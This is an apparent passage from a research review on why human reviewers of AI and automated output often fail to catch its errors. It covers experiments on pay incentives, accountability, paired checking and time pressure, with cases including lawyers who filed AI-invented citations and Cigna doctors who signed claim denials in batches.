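With the AI's help, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate, and it accepted more of the AI's mistakes. Deferring to the AI made less financial sense for this group, because someone who followed every recommendation would have been right 70% of the time, enough to keep part of the smaller bonus but none of the larger one.

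Johnson also looked at cases where a participant first made the correct diagnosis and then received wrong advice. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep their original answer, and the odds roughly tripled with an extra standard deviation of time. In the high-stakes group, extra time made practically no difference. Johnson suggests that people who can't verify their own judgement may defer to the AI under pressure.

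The study was small, and it changed the money and the story about the disease together, so either could have caused the difference. The bonus also depended on accuracy over the whole task, so it was not obvious how much money was at stake in any single diagnosis.

Perhaps the bonuses in all these experiments were too small. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. The students worked on six kinds of task known to produce reasoning errors. For their second set of questions, some could win about $1.30 for a correct answer, and others could win about $130, more than a typical student in the study received in a month.

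Students took about as long with the small bonus as with none at all. With the large bonus, they took about 40% longer, but their performance improved significantly on only one of the six tasks, the Cognitive Reflection Test. The gain there over the small bonus was about a fifth of a standard deviation. With the large bonus, 40% to 90% of answers were still wrong, depending on the task. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 economists and Harvard students to predict the results. On average, they expected performance to improve by 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one.

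One of the tasks uses the same calculation as the predictive value of a drug alert. Suppose 1% of women have breast cancer, and a scan is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. A woman with a positive scan then has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Only 11% of answers to problems of this kind came close to the correct figure. When the researchers gave the same information as numbers of women rather than percentages, with a diagram, 26% did.

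Wording mattered even more in a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Students solved an abstract version 14% of the time and a more familiar version, about under-age drinking, 57% of the time. Multiplying the bonus by 100 produced no clear improvement.

Enke and colleagues think that a large bonus makes people less likely to settle for the first answer that comes to mind. This is enough for the bat-and-ball problem, where a second look exposes the mistake. It doesn't help much when people lack a method for finding the right answer. The students were solving problems themselves, not reviewing a machine's work, so the experiment bears on review only indirectly. But they had plenty of time and a large bonus to work for, so lack of motivation is unlikely to explain most of their remaining mistakes.

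### Why the results disagree

One possible explanation for the conflicting results is that pay increases effort when it depends on a specific act and people think they can earn it, but the extra effort improves results only if it can reveal the fault. The table describes the experiments in these terms.

| Experiment | What the money depended on | What a correct decision required | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
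| Busse and colleagues | Each message | Reading a name | Fewer wrong acceptances |
| Beck and colleagues | Finishing in the top 10% | Comparing numbers or understanding accounting rules | Nothing measurable |
| Holstein and colleagues, flat bonus | Pressing "solve" and being right | Recognising a distorted photograph | Much less open reliance, no gain in accuracy |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Each answer | Remembering a film, or admitting ignorance | Modest gains when AI advice was available |
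| Shaw and Nave | Each answer, with feedback | Reworking a short puzzle | Twice as many rejections of wrong advice |
| Johnson | Accuracy over the whole task | Judging unfamiliar symptoms | More time and more overreliance |
| Enke and colleagues | Each answer | A second look or a method, depending on the task | More time with the large bonus, but better answers on only one task |

The evidence for the second part is fairly strong. The best evidence is from Enke and colleagues, because they offered the same bonus for different tasks and found a clear improvement only where a second look could expose the mistake. The film experiments mostly fit too. Without AI advice, money left accuracy unchanged in two of the three, presumably because effort can't help people remember a detail they never noticed. Money helped people who had AI advice because some of them stopped replacing what they remembered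 with a wrong answer.

There is less support for the idea that people work harder when a reward depends on specific decisions. The small bonus in Nairobi depended on specific answers, but students spent no more time with it than without it. The larger bonus in Johnson's study depended on overall accuracy and set a demanding target, yet people took longer over each diagnosis. People may therefore work harder when the stakes seem high, even if the reward doesn't depend on any particular decision.

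Where people put their effort may depend on exactly which act earns the money. Holstein and colleagues wanted people to think independently, but they paid a flat bonus for pressing "solve", so people pressed it. Paying reviewers for every fault they report would have a similar weakness, because it would also reward false reports. Busse and colleagues avoided this problem by paying people to accept good messages and penalising them for accepting bad ones, so someone who refused everything would have earned nothing.

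Paying for accuracy is harder in ordinary work. The researchers could do it because they already knew the right answers, but an organisation usually has people review a machine's work because it doesn't know them. Seeded faults, such as those in Yin, Su and Li's proposal, are an exception, because whoever plants them knows where they are.

This explanation also has the advantage of hindsight, because it was based on the results. A new experiment could test it by repeating Beck and colleagues' task with two kinds of bonus. Some workers would earn money for each faulty figure they caught and lose money for each correct one they rejected, while others would compete for a bonus paid only to the top tenth. If the explanation is right, the first group should catch more mistyped numbers than the second, but hardly any more of the faults that take an understanding of the rules to spot.

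## When being answerable to someone makes people check

An organisation that doesn't know the right answer can't easily pay reviewers for reaching it, but it can ask them how they reached theirs. A manager might pick one approved report a week and ask the reviewer what they looked at before approving it. This kind of accountability requires no bonus and doesn't change the signal. Whether it makes people check seems to depend on who will ask, when reviewers learn they may be asked, and what the questions will be about.

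### What kind of accountability makes people think

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed psychological experiments on accountability and found that it makes people think harder only under fairly narrow conditions. Before they make up their minds, people have to know that someone will question them, but they shouldn't know what that person thinks. The questioner should want accuracy and care more about how people reached the decision than about how it turned out. It also helps if the questioner is well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask.

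Being answerable works better when people know about it before they decide, because people who have already decided tend to defend their decision. In a 1983 experiment, Philip Tetlock gave people the evidence in a criminal case. Those who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict gave less weight to whatever they read first. Those who found out only after reading the evidence were as attached to their first impressions as people who never had to justify anything. A reviewer who learns only after approving a report that they will be interviewed about it will likewise tend to look for reasons why approving it was sensible.

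If people know what the questioner wants to hear, the easiest thing to do is say it. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy among staff from several agencies. Accountability could push them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Similarly, if a manager plainly wants a product released on Friday, the safest thing for a reviewer to do is approve the work.

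When faults are rare, questions about outcomes reveal little about whether a reviewer checked. Suppose 1% of a machine's reports are faulty, and a manager later examines 20 reports that a reviewer approved without opening. There is an 82% chance that none of them is faulty. Asking which sources the reviewer consulted for one of those reports would reveal more. But reviewers can prepare for questions about process by opening every source and closing it again. Many of the medical students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment missed a fault even though they had opened the page that described it.

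In an interview with journalist Julie Beck, Tetlock said that accountability nearly always affects decisions, but not always for the better. He described it as a matter of "who must answer to whom for what under what ground rules". Researchers have linked accountability to harmful effects, including flawed performance evaluations, wasted resources and more stereotyping of older people (Hall, 2015).

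### Students, pilots and recruiters

The best evidence that accountability reduces automation bias comes from a 2000 experiment on students by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. The students did a simulated flying task with a monitoring aid that was sometimes wrong. Some learned at the start that they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. They checked the aid's advice more and made fewer omission and commission errors than students who did not have to answer for anything.

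*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result for 52 students in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more identification errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time. This difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

Wilkins (2019) points out in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* that earlier experiments on accountability had a researcher present who acted as an authority figure. Most reviewers have nobody watching them. Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner and no authority figure present. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the rest believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared and in their scores, but not significantly in how prepared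 they felt to justify their decisions. Sharing resources in a game is also quite different from looking for faults.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested accountability on airline pilots in simulated flights where the automation sometimes missed a problem or gave a false indication. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. The researchers then found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it against other instruments and less likely to make errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, likewise report less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable.

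The link between feeling accountable and checking is a correlation. Researchers could decide which pilots to hold accountable, but not which pilots felt accountable. A conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check the instruments, without either causing the other. Checking may also have come first, since pilots who have just checked all their instruments have good reason to describe themselves as accountable. Comparing pilots who were held accountable with those who weren't could show cause and effect, but that comparison found no effect. Perhaps professional pilots already answer to so many people that one more made no difference, but the experiment didn't test this.

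The pilots also "remembered" seeing cues they had expected but that were not there. This is a problem for holding reviewers accountable through interviews, because a reviewer could sincerely describe evidence that never existed. A log of what they opened would be more reliable.

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested the effect of accountability on a task closer to reviewing AI output. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as recruiters. For each of two jobs, an AI system's dashboard rated ten applicants, and the participant had to choose five. The researchers had planted three errors in each set of ratings. Two applicants scored too high despite lacking an essential qualification, and one scored too low because the system had failed to recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

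One group received only basic instructions. A second also read that similar systems had made errors and that verifying the ratings was essential. A third read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

| Instructions | Agreed they had checked because they felt responsible (out of 5) | Detailed pages opened, first job | Detailed pages opened, second job | Right applicants chosen (out of 5), first and second job |
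|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2.6 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 4.1 and 4.5 |
| Warning about errors | 2.7 | 15.2 | 14.8 | 4.4 and 4.4 |
| Responsibility | 3.5 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 and 4.2 |

People in the responsibility group were more likely to say they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible. But according to the logs, they had not checked significantly more than people given basic instructions. If people can wrongly believe that feeling responsible made them check, the pilots' descriptions of themselves deserve some caution too.

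The warning about errors did better on some measures. It nearly doubled the number of detailed pages people opened for the first job, and it made them spend more time reading the applicants' conversations with a chatbot for the second. This is evidence against the view that consequences matter more than attention. The warning may have done better because it made people expect more errors, while the other instructions mentioned a duty without suggesting that the ratings might be wrong.

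Neither instruction led to better choices, possibly because all three groups were already choosing more than four of the five right applicants. The finding about responsibility is also uncertain. With only about 30 people in each group, the data are compatible with anything from four fewer detailed pages to eight more for the first job, a range that includes the warning's effect of seven. The instructions met several of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, because people knew before deciding that they would have to explain their reasoning, but nobody stood to lose anything by explaining it badly.

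### Doctors who have to give a reason

Researchers have tested workplace accountability on doctors who prescribe antibiotics for colds and acute bronchitis, which the drugs usually don't help. Earlier campaigns had mostly tried to teach doctors the guidelines. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the plan for a large trial, points out that this may achieve little if doctors already know them.

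The trial compared three measures. With "accountable justification", a doctor who ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses saw a prompt to justify the order in writing. With "peer comparison", doctors received emails comparing their prescribing with that of colleagues who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics. With "suggested alternatives", the software listed other treatments. The third measure is a useful comparison because it involved no accountability.

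*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) describes how the measures worked in a pilot at a Chicago clinic. The doctor's written reason went into the patient's record, where other clinicians could read it. If the doctor left the box empty, the record stated that the doctor had given no justification. If the doctor cancelled the order, nothing appeared in the record. The monthly emails told the best tenth of doctors "You are a top performer", and told the rest that they were not top performers and were prescribing too many unnecessary antibiotics.

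The full trial covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Researchers randomly assigned each practice none, one, two or all three of the measures for 18 months. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that they then followed the clinicians for another year after the measures ended. The table shows the percentage of visits at which clinicians prescribed an antibiotic inappropriately. The follow-up used a separate analysis, so its starting rates don't exactly match the trial's final rates.

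| Group | Start of trial | After 18 months | Change relative to controls (95% interval) | Following year, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 24.1% | 13.1% | – | 14.2% → 11.8% |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 points (−9.1 to −2.9) | 6.1% → 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 points (−6.9 to −1.6) | 4.8% → 6.3% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 points (−7.8 to +0.1) | 7.4% → 8.8% |

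Accountable justification and peer comparison did significantly better than the control group, and suggested alternatives did not. These results don't show that accountability works better than a prompt. The estimated effects of peer comparison and suggested alternatives differ by only 0.2 points, and the interval for suggested alternatives extends just past zero. Accountable justification was only two points ahead of suggested alternatives, and the intervals are six to eight points wide. To show that accountability beat the prompt, the researchers would have had to compare the two directly and find a clear difference.

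Accountable justification also involved more than accountability. The alert reminded doctors of the guideline, and doctors could avoid the effort of typing a reason by cancelling the order. The forced steps in Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' dialog boxes imposed a similar burden without making users accountable to anyone. Some doctors may have cancelled the antibiotic because they didn't want colleagues to read a weak justification, and others to save themselves the typing.

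The control group's prescribing fell by 11 points, a larger drop than any of the measures added. In the pilot, inappropriate prescribing among the 28 clinicians fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, and none of the three measures made a significant difference. Even among clinicians who received none of them, it fell from 12.3% to 3.4%. Persell and colleagues suspect a Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know someone is studying them. They also think clinicians in the same clinic may have influenced one another.

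If that is right, the doctors in the control group were also accountable, in a loose sense. They had volunteered for a study of antibiotic prescribing and knew that researchers were counting their prescriptions. In that case, the trial would understate the effect of accountability, because researchers were observing both groups. But the data can't confirm this, and CIDRAP describes the fall in the control group as part of a long-term trend.

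A year after the trial ended, only the peer comparison group was still prescribing significantly less than the controls. The rate in the accountable justification group had risen by four points, the largest increase of the three, and was now higher than in the suggested alternatives group. The researchers suggest that doctors soon noticed when the software stopped prompting them, whereas nothing on the screen changed for doctors who had been receiving emails. They also think peer comparison may have led doctors to see careful prescribing as part of being a good professional. Debra Goff, an antibiotics specialist quoted by CIDRAP, attributed the lasting effect to competitiveness and "public shaming". But the emails went to individual doctors, who did not have to justify themselves to anyone, so the effect of peer comparison may depend more on self-image than on accountability.

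The trial also measured what doctors prescribed, not whether they checked. Doctors could follow the guideline without examining the patient any more closely. They knew exactly what the people behind the alert wanted, and in that situation Lerner and Tetlock would expect conformity more than careful thought. Conformity helps when the guideline is right, but it is of little use to an organisation that wants reviewers to find out whether a particular piece of work is faulty.

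### A later trial with written reasons

Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, tested whether alerts, some of which required a written reason, would reduce unnecessary tests and treatment. Their trial covered 371 clinicians at 60 practices. All were offered a short online course, and those at half of the practices also saw the alerts for 18 months. The alerts described possible harms and good practice. Clinicians who went ahead with a prostate cancer test for a man over 75, or a urine test for an older woman, also had to give a reason that would appear in the patient's record. A third alert, about treating diabetes too aggressively, did not require a reason.

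Compared with the course alone, the alerts reduced prostate tests by 8.7 per 100 patients a year, urine tests without a recorded reason by 5.5, and excessive diabetes treatment by only 1.4. The two alerts that required a reason had the largest effects, as one would expect if accountability mattered, but it's probably also easier to skip a test than to withdraw a drug that a patient already takes. Persell and colleagues put the warnings about harm, the statements about good practice and the request for a reason into the same alerts, so their trial can't show which of these caused the reductions.

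The result for urine tests could also partly reflect better record-keeping. The researchers counted a test as unnecessary if the record contained no symptom or other reason for it, so a clinician who responded to the alert by recording symptoms more carefully would have improved the figures without ordering fewer tests. Persell and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't fully distinguish unnecessary testing from poor record-keeping.

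After the researchers switched off the alerts, prostate testing rose again in the group that had seen them, according to HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025). Urine testing in that group stayed lower than in the control group throughout the following year. Both alerts had required a reason, so losing that requirement can't alone explain why one effect faded and the other lasted.

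### When two people share the check

Many organisations add a second reviewer when faults get through. If each reviewer misses 30% of faults and they work independently, only 9% will get past both. But they may not work independently, because each may rely on the other and neither is clearly answerable for a mistake.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on the simulated flying task. One member of each pair flew the aircraft and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The researchers told both that they were responsible for monitoring. Six times, the automated aid gave no alert about an event that needed a response, and another six times it gave an instruction that conflicted with the instrument readings.

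Having a second person made no significant difference. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six false instructions. If two people had each missed events at that rate independently, a pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six. The multiplication problems may partly explain why pairs did worse than that, since co-pilots weren't watching the gauges while solving them.

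The same experiment tested two attention interventions. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid had no effect on either kind of error. Telling people during training that they must verify the instructions, instead of only that they could, made no significant difference either. But people who learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them followed fewer false instructions (2.59, compared with 3.84 after the usual training), though they missed just as many unannounced events. This is a modest exception to Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias.

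Psychologists call people's tendency to make less effort in a group "social loafing". *Automation* cites a 1989 study in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors when spotting brief flashes on a screen as people who worked alone.

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before giving it to a patient. In a 2021 study, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses at an Australian children's hospital. Where the rules required a second check, the second nurse worked independently only about 1% of the time. In more than 90% of cases, the check was "primed", meaning the second nurse already knew what the first had concluded, for instance because the first had read out the dose and asked for confirmation. Primed checks were not clearly associated with fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check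 a drug that didn't require it, although nurses who volunteer for extra checks may be more careful in general.

In a primed check, for example, the second nurse is answerable to a colleague whose view they already know. The nurse can agree in a moment, but disagreeing means redoing the calculation and telling the colleague that they are wrong.

People can also treat the machine as a colleague who is responsible for the task. In another of Skitka's experiments, 39 students who had used the automated aid said afterwards how far it had let them hand over responsibility. The more they felt it had, the more errors they made (the correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors). This is again only a correlation, and students may have described the aid that way because they had followed it throughout. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*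 warns that software can erode accountability by weakening users' sense that they are making the decisions.

### Lawyers who file invented cases

Few reviewers are more accountable than lawyers. They sign what they file, a judge and an opponent read it, and a court can fine them or refer them for professional discipline. Yet lawyers keep filing documents that cite cases invented by AI systems, even though checking whether a case exists takes a few minutes.

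In the best-known example, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT in 2023 to research a claim against the airline Avianca, and the resulting court filing cited several cases that did not exist. A colleague signed the filing without checking the research. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The lawyer who had done the research said he hadn't realised ChatGPT could make up cases.

Penalties have since become harsher. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations and referred them to the state bar. One had added citations from ChatGPT without verifying them, and the others had relied on him. The judge wrote that if fines and public embarrassment were effective deterrents, there would not be so many cases to cite. By October 2025, a public list kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, included more than 400 court decisions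 worldwide involving material invented by AI systems.

That number doesn't show that sanctions fail. Nobody knows how many lawyers look up every case because they fear a sanction, and the list has grown while lawyers used AI more and judges became more alert to the problem. Many of the decisions also concern people who represented themselves and had no licence to lose.

The threat of a sanction depends on how severe it is, how likely the lawyer is to be caught, and how often the AI system invents a case. Suppose that checking every citation in a document takes an hour, which a lawyer values at $300. One document in 50 contains an invented case, the court or the opponent spots half of these, and the fine is $5,000. Skipping the check then saves $300 but loses an average of $50 in fines (1/50 × 1/2 × $5,000). If the fine were the only consideration, it would have to reach $30,000 before checking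 was worthwhile. If being caught would also lose the lawyer $100,000 in business, the average loss from skipping the check is over $1,000, so checking is the better choice.

In this calculation, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of being caught, but the two may affect behaviour differently. A lawyer who files one unchecked document a week will go about two years, on average, before the first sanction. A larger fine doesn't shorten that wait, and each filing without a sanction makes the risk seem smaller. If courts caught every invented case, the average wait would be about one year, and lawyers would hear about colleagues' sanctions twice as often. Similarly, research on crime generally finds that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

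Neither helps with a lawyer who believes that the AI system never invents cases, as the lawyer in the Avianca case apparently did. Such a lawyer sees no risk of being fined, so even a large fine gives them no reason to check.

### Blame without control

Holding people accountable makes sense only if they could have caught the fault. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people who work with automated systems often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. She called these people a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

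One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Public accounts put much of the blame on the operators. Elish objects that responsibility stays with the nearest person even after control has passed to a system that others designed. She does not claim that operators never make mistakes.

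Her argument is about who gets blamed, and she did not measure whether blame makes people check. But it does show a problem with using accountability to make them check. An organisation that can blame a reviewer for a missed fault has less reason to make faults easier to find or to give the reviewer enough time to look.

In Lijo's search model, a reviewer who bears all 600 minutes of harm has reason to check once 0.85% of items are faulty. If the reviewer can't see the machine's data and finding a fault takes five hours instead of five minutes, that threshold rises to 51%. Multiplying the blame by ten lowers it to 5%, but at a fault rate of 10% the reviewer would then need to spend almost three and a half hours on each item. Few jobs allow that, so the reviewer must either approve work without an adequate check or refuse to approve it.

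## How time pressure and workload limit checking

Many reviewers have less time than a proper check takes. They may face a deadline on a single decision, like a pathologist who has a minute to judge an image. They may have competing tasks, like a pilot who flies the aircraft while watching the automation. Or they may have a quota, such as several hundred insurance claims to clear by the end of the day. People call all of these time pressure, but they limit checking in different ways.

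In Lijo's search model, a reviewer under no pressure should check each item for about 12 minutes if 10% of items are faulty, as in the earlier example.

A deadline of three minutes cuts that search short. With competing tasks, the reviewer can keep looking, but every minute of checking takes time from other work. If each minute counts as three because other work is waiting, the best checking time falls to about seven minutes. A quota of 200 items in an eight-hour day leaves an average of 2.4 minutes per item, before subtracting time for repairs.

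| Situation | Checking time per item | Faults found | Items with an escaped fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 12 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| Deadline of three minutes | 3 minutes | 45% | 5.5% |
| Other work triples the value of a minute | 7 minutes | 74% | 2.6% |
| 200 items in eight hours | 2.4 minutes | 38% | 6.2% |

Raising the stakes helps only the reviewer with competing tasks. If an escaped fault took up 20 hours instead of ten, that reviewer should check for about ten minutes instead of seven. Reviewers with a deadline or a quota are already using all the time they have, so a larger bonus can't increase their checking unless they miss the deadline or work late. An accurate alert can still help a reviewer with a quota by showing which items deserve more than 2.4 minutes.

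### When other tasks compete

A 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh is the classic evidence on competing tasks. In a flight simulation, people were poor at noticing the failures of a reliable automated monitoring system when they also had to steer and manage the fuel by hand. They detected the failures well when monitoring was their only task and looking at the gauges took no time away from anything else.

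Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies and found automation bias even when people had only one task. Many researchers had concluded that it occurs only when people are doing several things at once. The single tasks in which it occurred typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and verifying the machine's answer was complex. Checking a diagnosis can mean gathering and comparing several findings, whereas a glance may show that a gauge is normal. A laborious check can therefore put people off even when they have nothing else to do. Only six of the studies were in health care, however, and few of the 40 reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

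Lyell and colleagues varied the workload in their prescribing experiment. Some patients needed three drugs and others eight. For some of the shorter lists, the software interrupted students while they were reading the drug reference and made them find and remember three pieces of information to calculate a dose. When the alerts were wrong, students missed the seeded fault in 79% of cases with the short list alone, 79% with the short list and an interruption, and 75% with the long list.

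This is evidence against the idea that a heavier workload worsens automation bias, and it agrees with Ancker and colleagues' finding that busier clinicians accepted reminders about as often as others. But the students were already missing so many faults that their miss rate had little room to rise, and they could return to the drug reference after the interruption.

The students did not read much more when they had more to check. According to *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, those who opened the drug reference spent 33.6% of their time in it with short drug lists and 19.5% with long ones. Based on the typical time they took per patient, that is roughly a minute in both cases, although the long list had five more drugs to look up. Another analysis of the experiment found that students who missed faults experienced a lower mental load than those who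 caught them, so a high load may partly be a sign that someone is checking.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students supervise the life-support system of a simulated space capsule while doing two other tasks, one of which was to record the carbon dioxide level every minute. Most of the students had an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Verifying a diagnosis usually meant looking up two to four readings, each of which stayed on the screen for ten seconds after a mouse click.

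The aid improved the students' performance on the extra tasks as well as on the faults, so they probably spent some of the time it saved on those tasks. Manzey and colleagues also describe earlier studies of a similar task, in which 21% to 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, most of them without fully checking it. But everyone in the 2012 experiment had the extra tasks, so it can't show how much those tasks reduced checking.

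### Giving people more seconds to decide

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested the effect of deadlines by asking 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a course. The workers saw ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, along with an AI's prediction. They had practised on 15 cases and been told that the AI was 85% accurate. The researchers reversed a correct AI prediction in eight of the 36 test cases.

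Workers disagreed with 48% of the reversed predictions when they had ten seconds and 67% when they had 25. They couldn't move on early, so they gained nothing by hurrying. In the other cases they disagreed about 10% of the time however long they had, so the extra seconds didn't simply make them disagree more often overall. The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 27 percentage points for 15 extra seconds.

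In a second experiment, with 479 people, extra time had almost no effect. The AI used only seven of the ten facts, so people could use information the AI lacked. Some groups had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and ten seconds when it was high. The table shows how often people were right when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low.

| What people saw | Time for these cases | Correct predictions |
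|---|---|---|
| AI prediction, same time for every case | 17.5 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI prediction, extra time when the AI was unsure | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| AI prediction, extra time and the AI's confidence | 25 seconds | 43.8% |
| No AI prediction | 25 seconds | 61.8% |

Lack of time can't explain why people who saw the AI's prediction did so much worse than people who had the same 25 seconds without it. Telling people that the AI was unsure helped a little, perhaps because it gave them a reason to expect a mistake. Every group that was told the AI's confidence also got extra time on these cases, so the two effects are hard to separate. Extra time may have helped more in the first experiment because the reversed predictions contradicted evidence that even the AI had read correctly, while the AI's own mistakes were probably harder to see.

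Time pressure can also greatly increase overreliance while barely affecting overall accuracy. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), 316 people worked through logic puzzles about which medicine to give an imaginary alien. Half of them saw a countdown for the whole 20-minute session and a 60-second timer for each puzzle. The puzzle timer turned red at zero, but they could keep working. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time and a wrong or second-best one otherwise.

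The timers led people who saw the AI's recommendation before answering to follow 59% of these poor recommendations instead of 41%. Their average score fell only from 77% to 74%, because the AI was usually right, and their time per puzzle fell from 76 seconds to 41. A manager who looked only at speed and average accuracy would probably keep the timers.

In another experiment, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes for the same people. Overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, but the difference was not significant. People who had worked against the timers kept working quickly after the timers disappeared. If reviewers behave the same way, those who have learned to hurry may not start checking again as soon as a deadline is lifted.

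Time pressure can make people rely on AI less. Swaroop and colleagues cite experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation. They usually relied on it less when they had less time to revise their answers. One explanation is that hurried people tend to keep the answer they already have, whether it came from the AI or from themselves.

Under time pressure, experts may move their estimates closer to an AI's without abandoning their own judgement more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. Each time, they had a time limit for half of the images. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common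 type of DNA test.

In about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer. This was no more frequent under the time limit, but the wrong answers were further from the truth. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), whose 560 estimates appear to come from the same experiment, reports that the experts' reliance on the AI was 0.49 without a time limit and 0.55 with one, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement with it. The AI still made the experts more accurate overall and reduced the effect of the time limit.

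People who spend longer on a task don't always check it better. In Beck and colleagues' experiment with emissions figures, the time workers spent had almost no correlation with their accuracy (below 0.04). After the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics and the experimental conditions, slower workers missed fewer faults but also rejected more correct figures. These workers chose their own pace, and a person may be slow because they are careful or because they are confused. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a deadline would do, but it suggests that an organisation can't judge the quality of a check by how long it took.

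### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

A quota can leave too little time to check. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, were rejecting claims without opening the patients' files.

Cigna's software compared each test or procedure with a list of conditions for which the company considered it acceptable. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the software marked the claim for denial. A company doctor then signed the denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said that "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

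Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy nearly 80 full-time doctors for the two months.

One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Even if that doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, each claim would have received less than ten seconds. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared. ProPublica does not mention a fixed quota, but a workload that large would limit checking as a quota would.

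One of the rejected claims was for a $350 blood test that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had taken because of bone pain. Cigna said the test was not medically necessary, although it had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

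In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a denial. The company therefore risked little by wrongly denying a claim, which could cost the patient several hundred dollars.

A proper review would also have removed much of the benefit to Cigna. Former executives said that denying a claim in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the system, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, less than a doctor's review would probably have cost. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team developed the system, told ProPublica that manual reviews would have meant hiring many more doctors.

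Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not keep anyone from receiving care. The company did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. Official inquiries followed the article by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong. Patients in California filed a class action in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of it to proceed.

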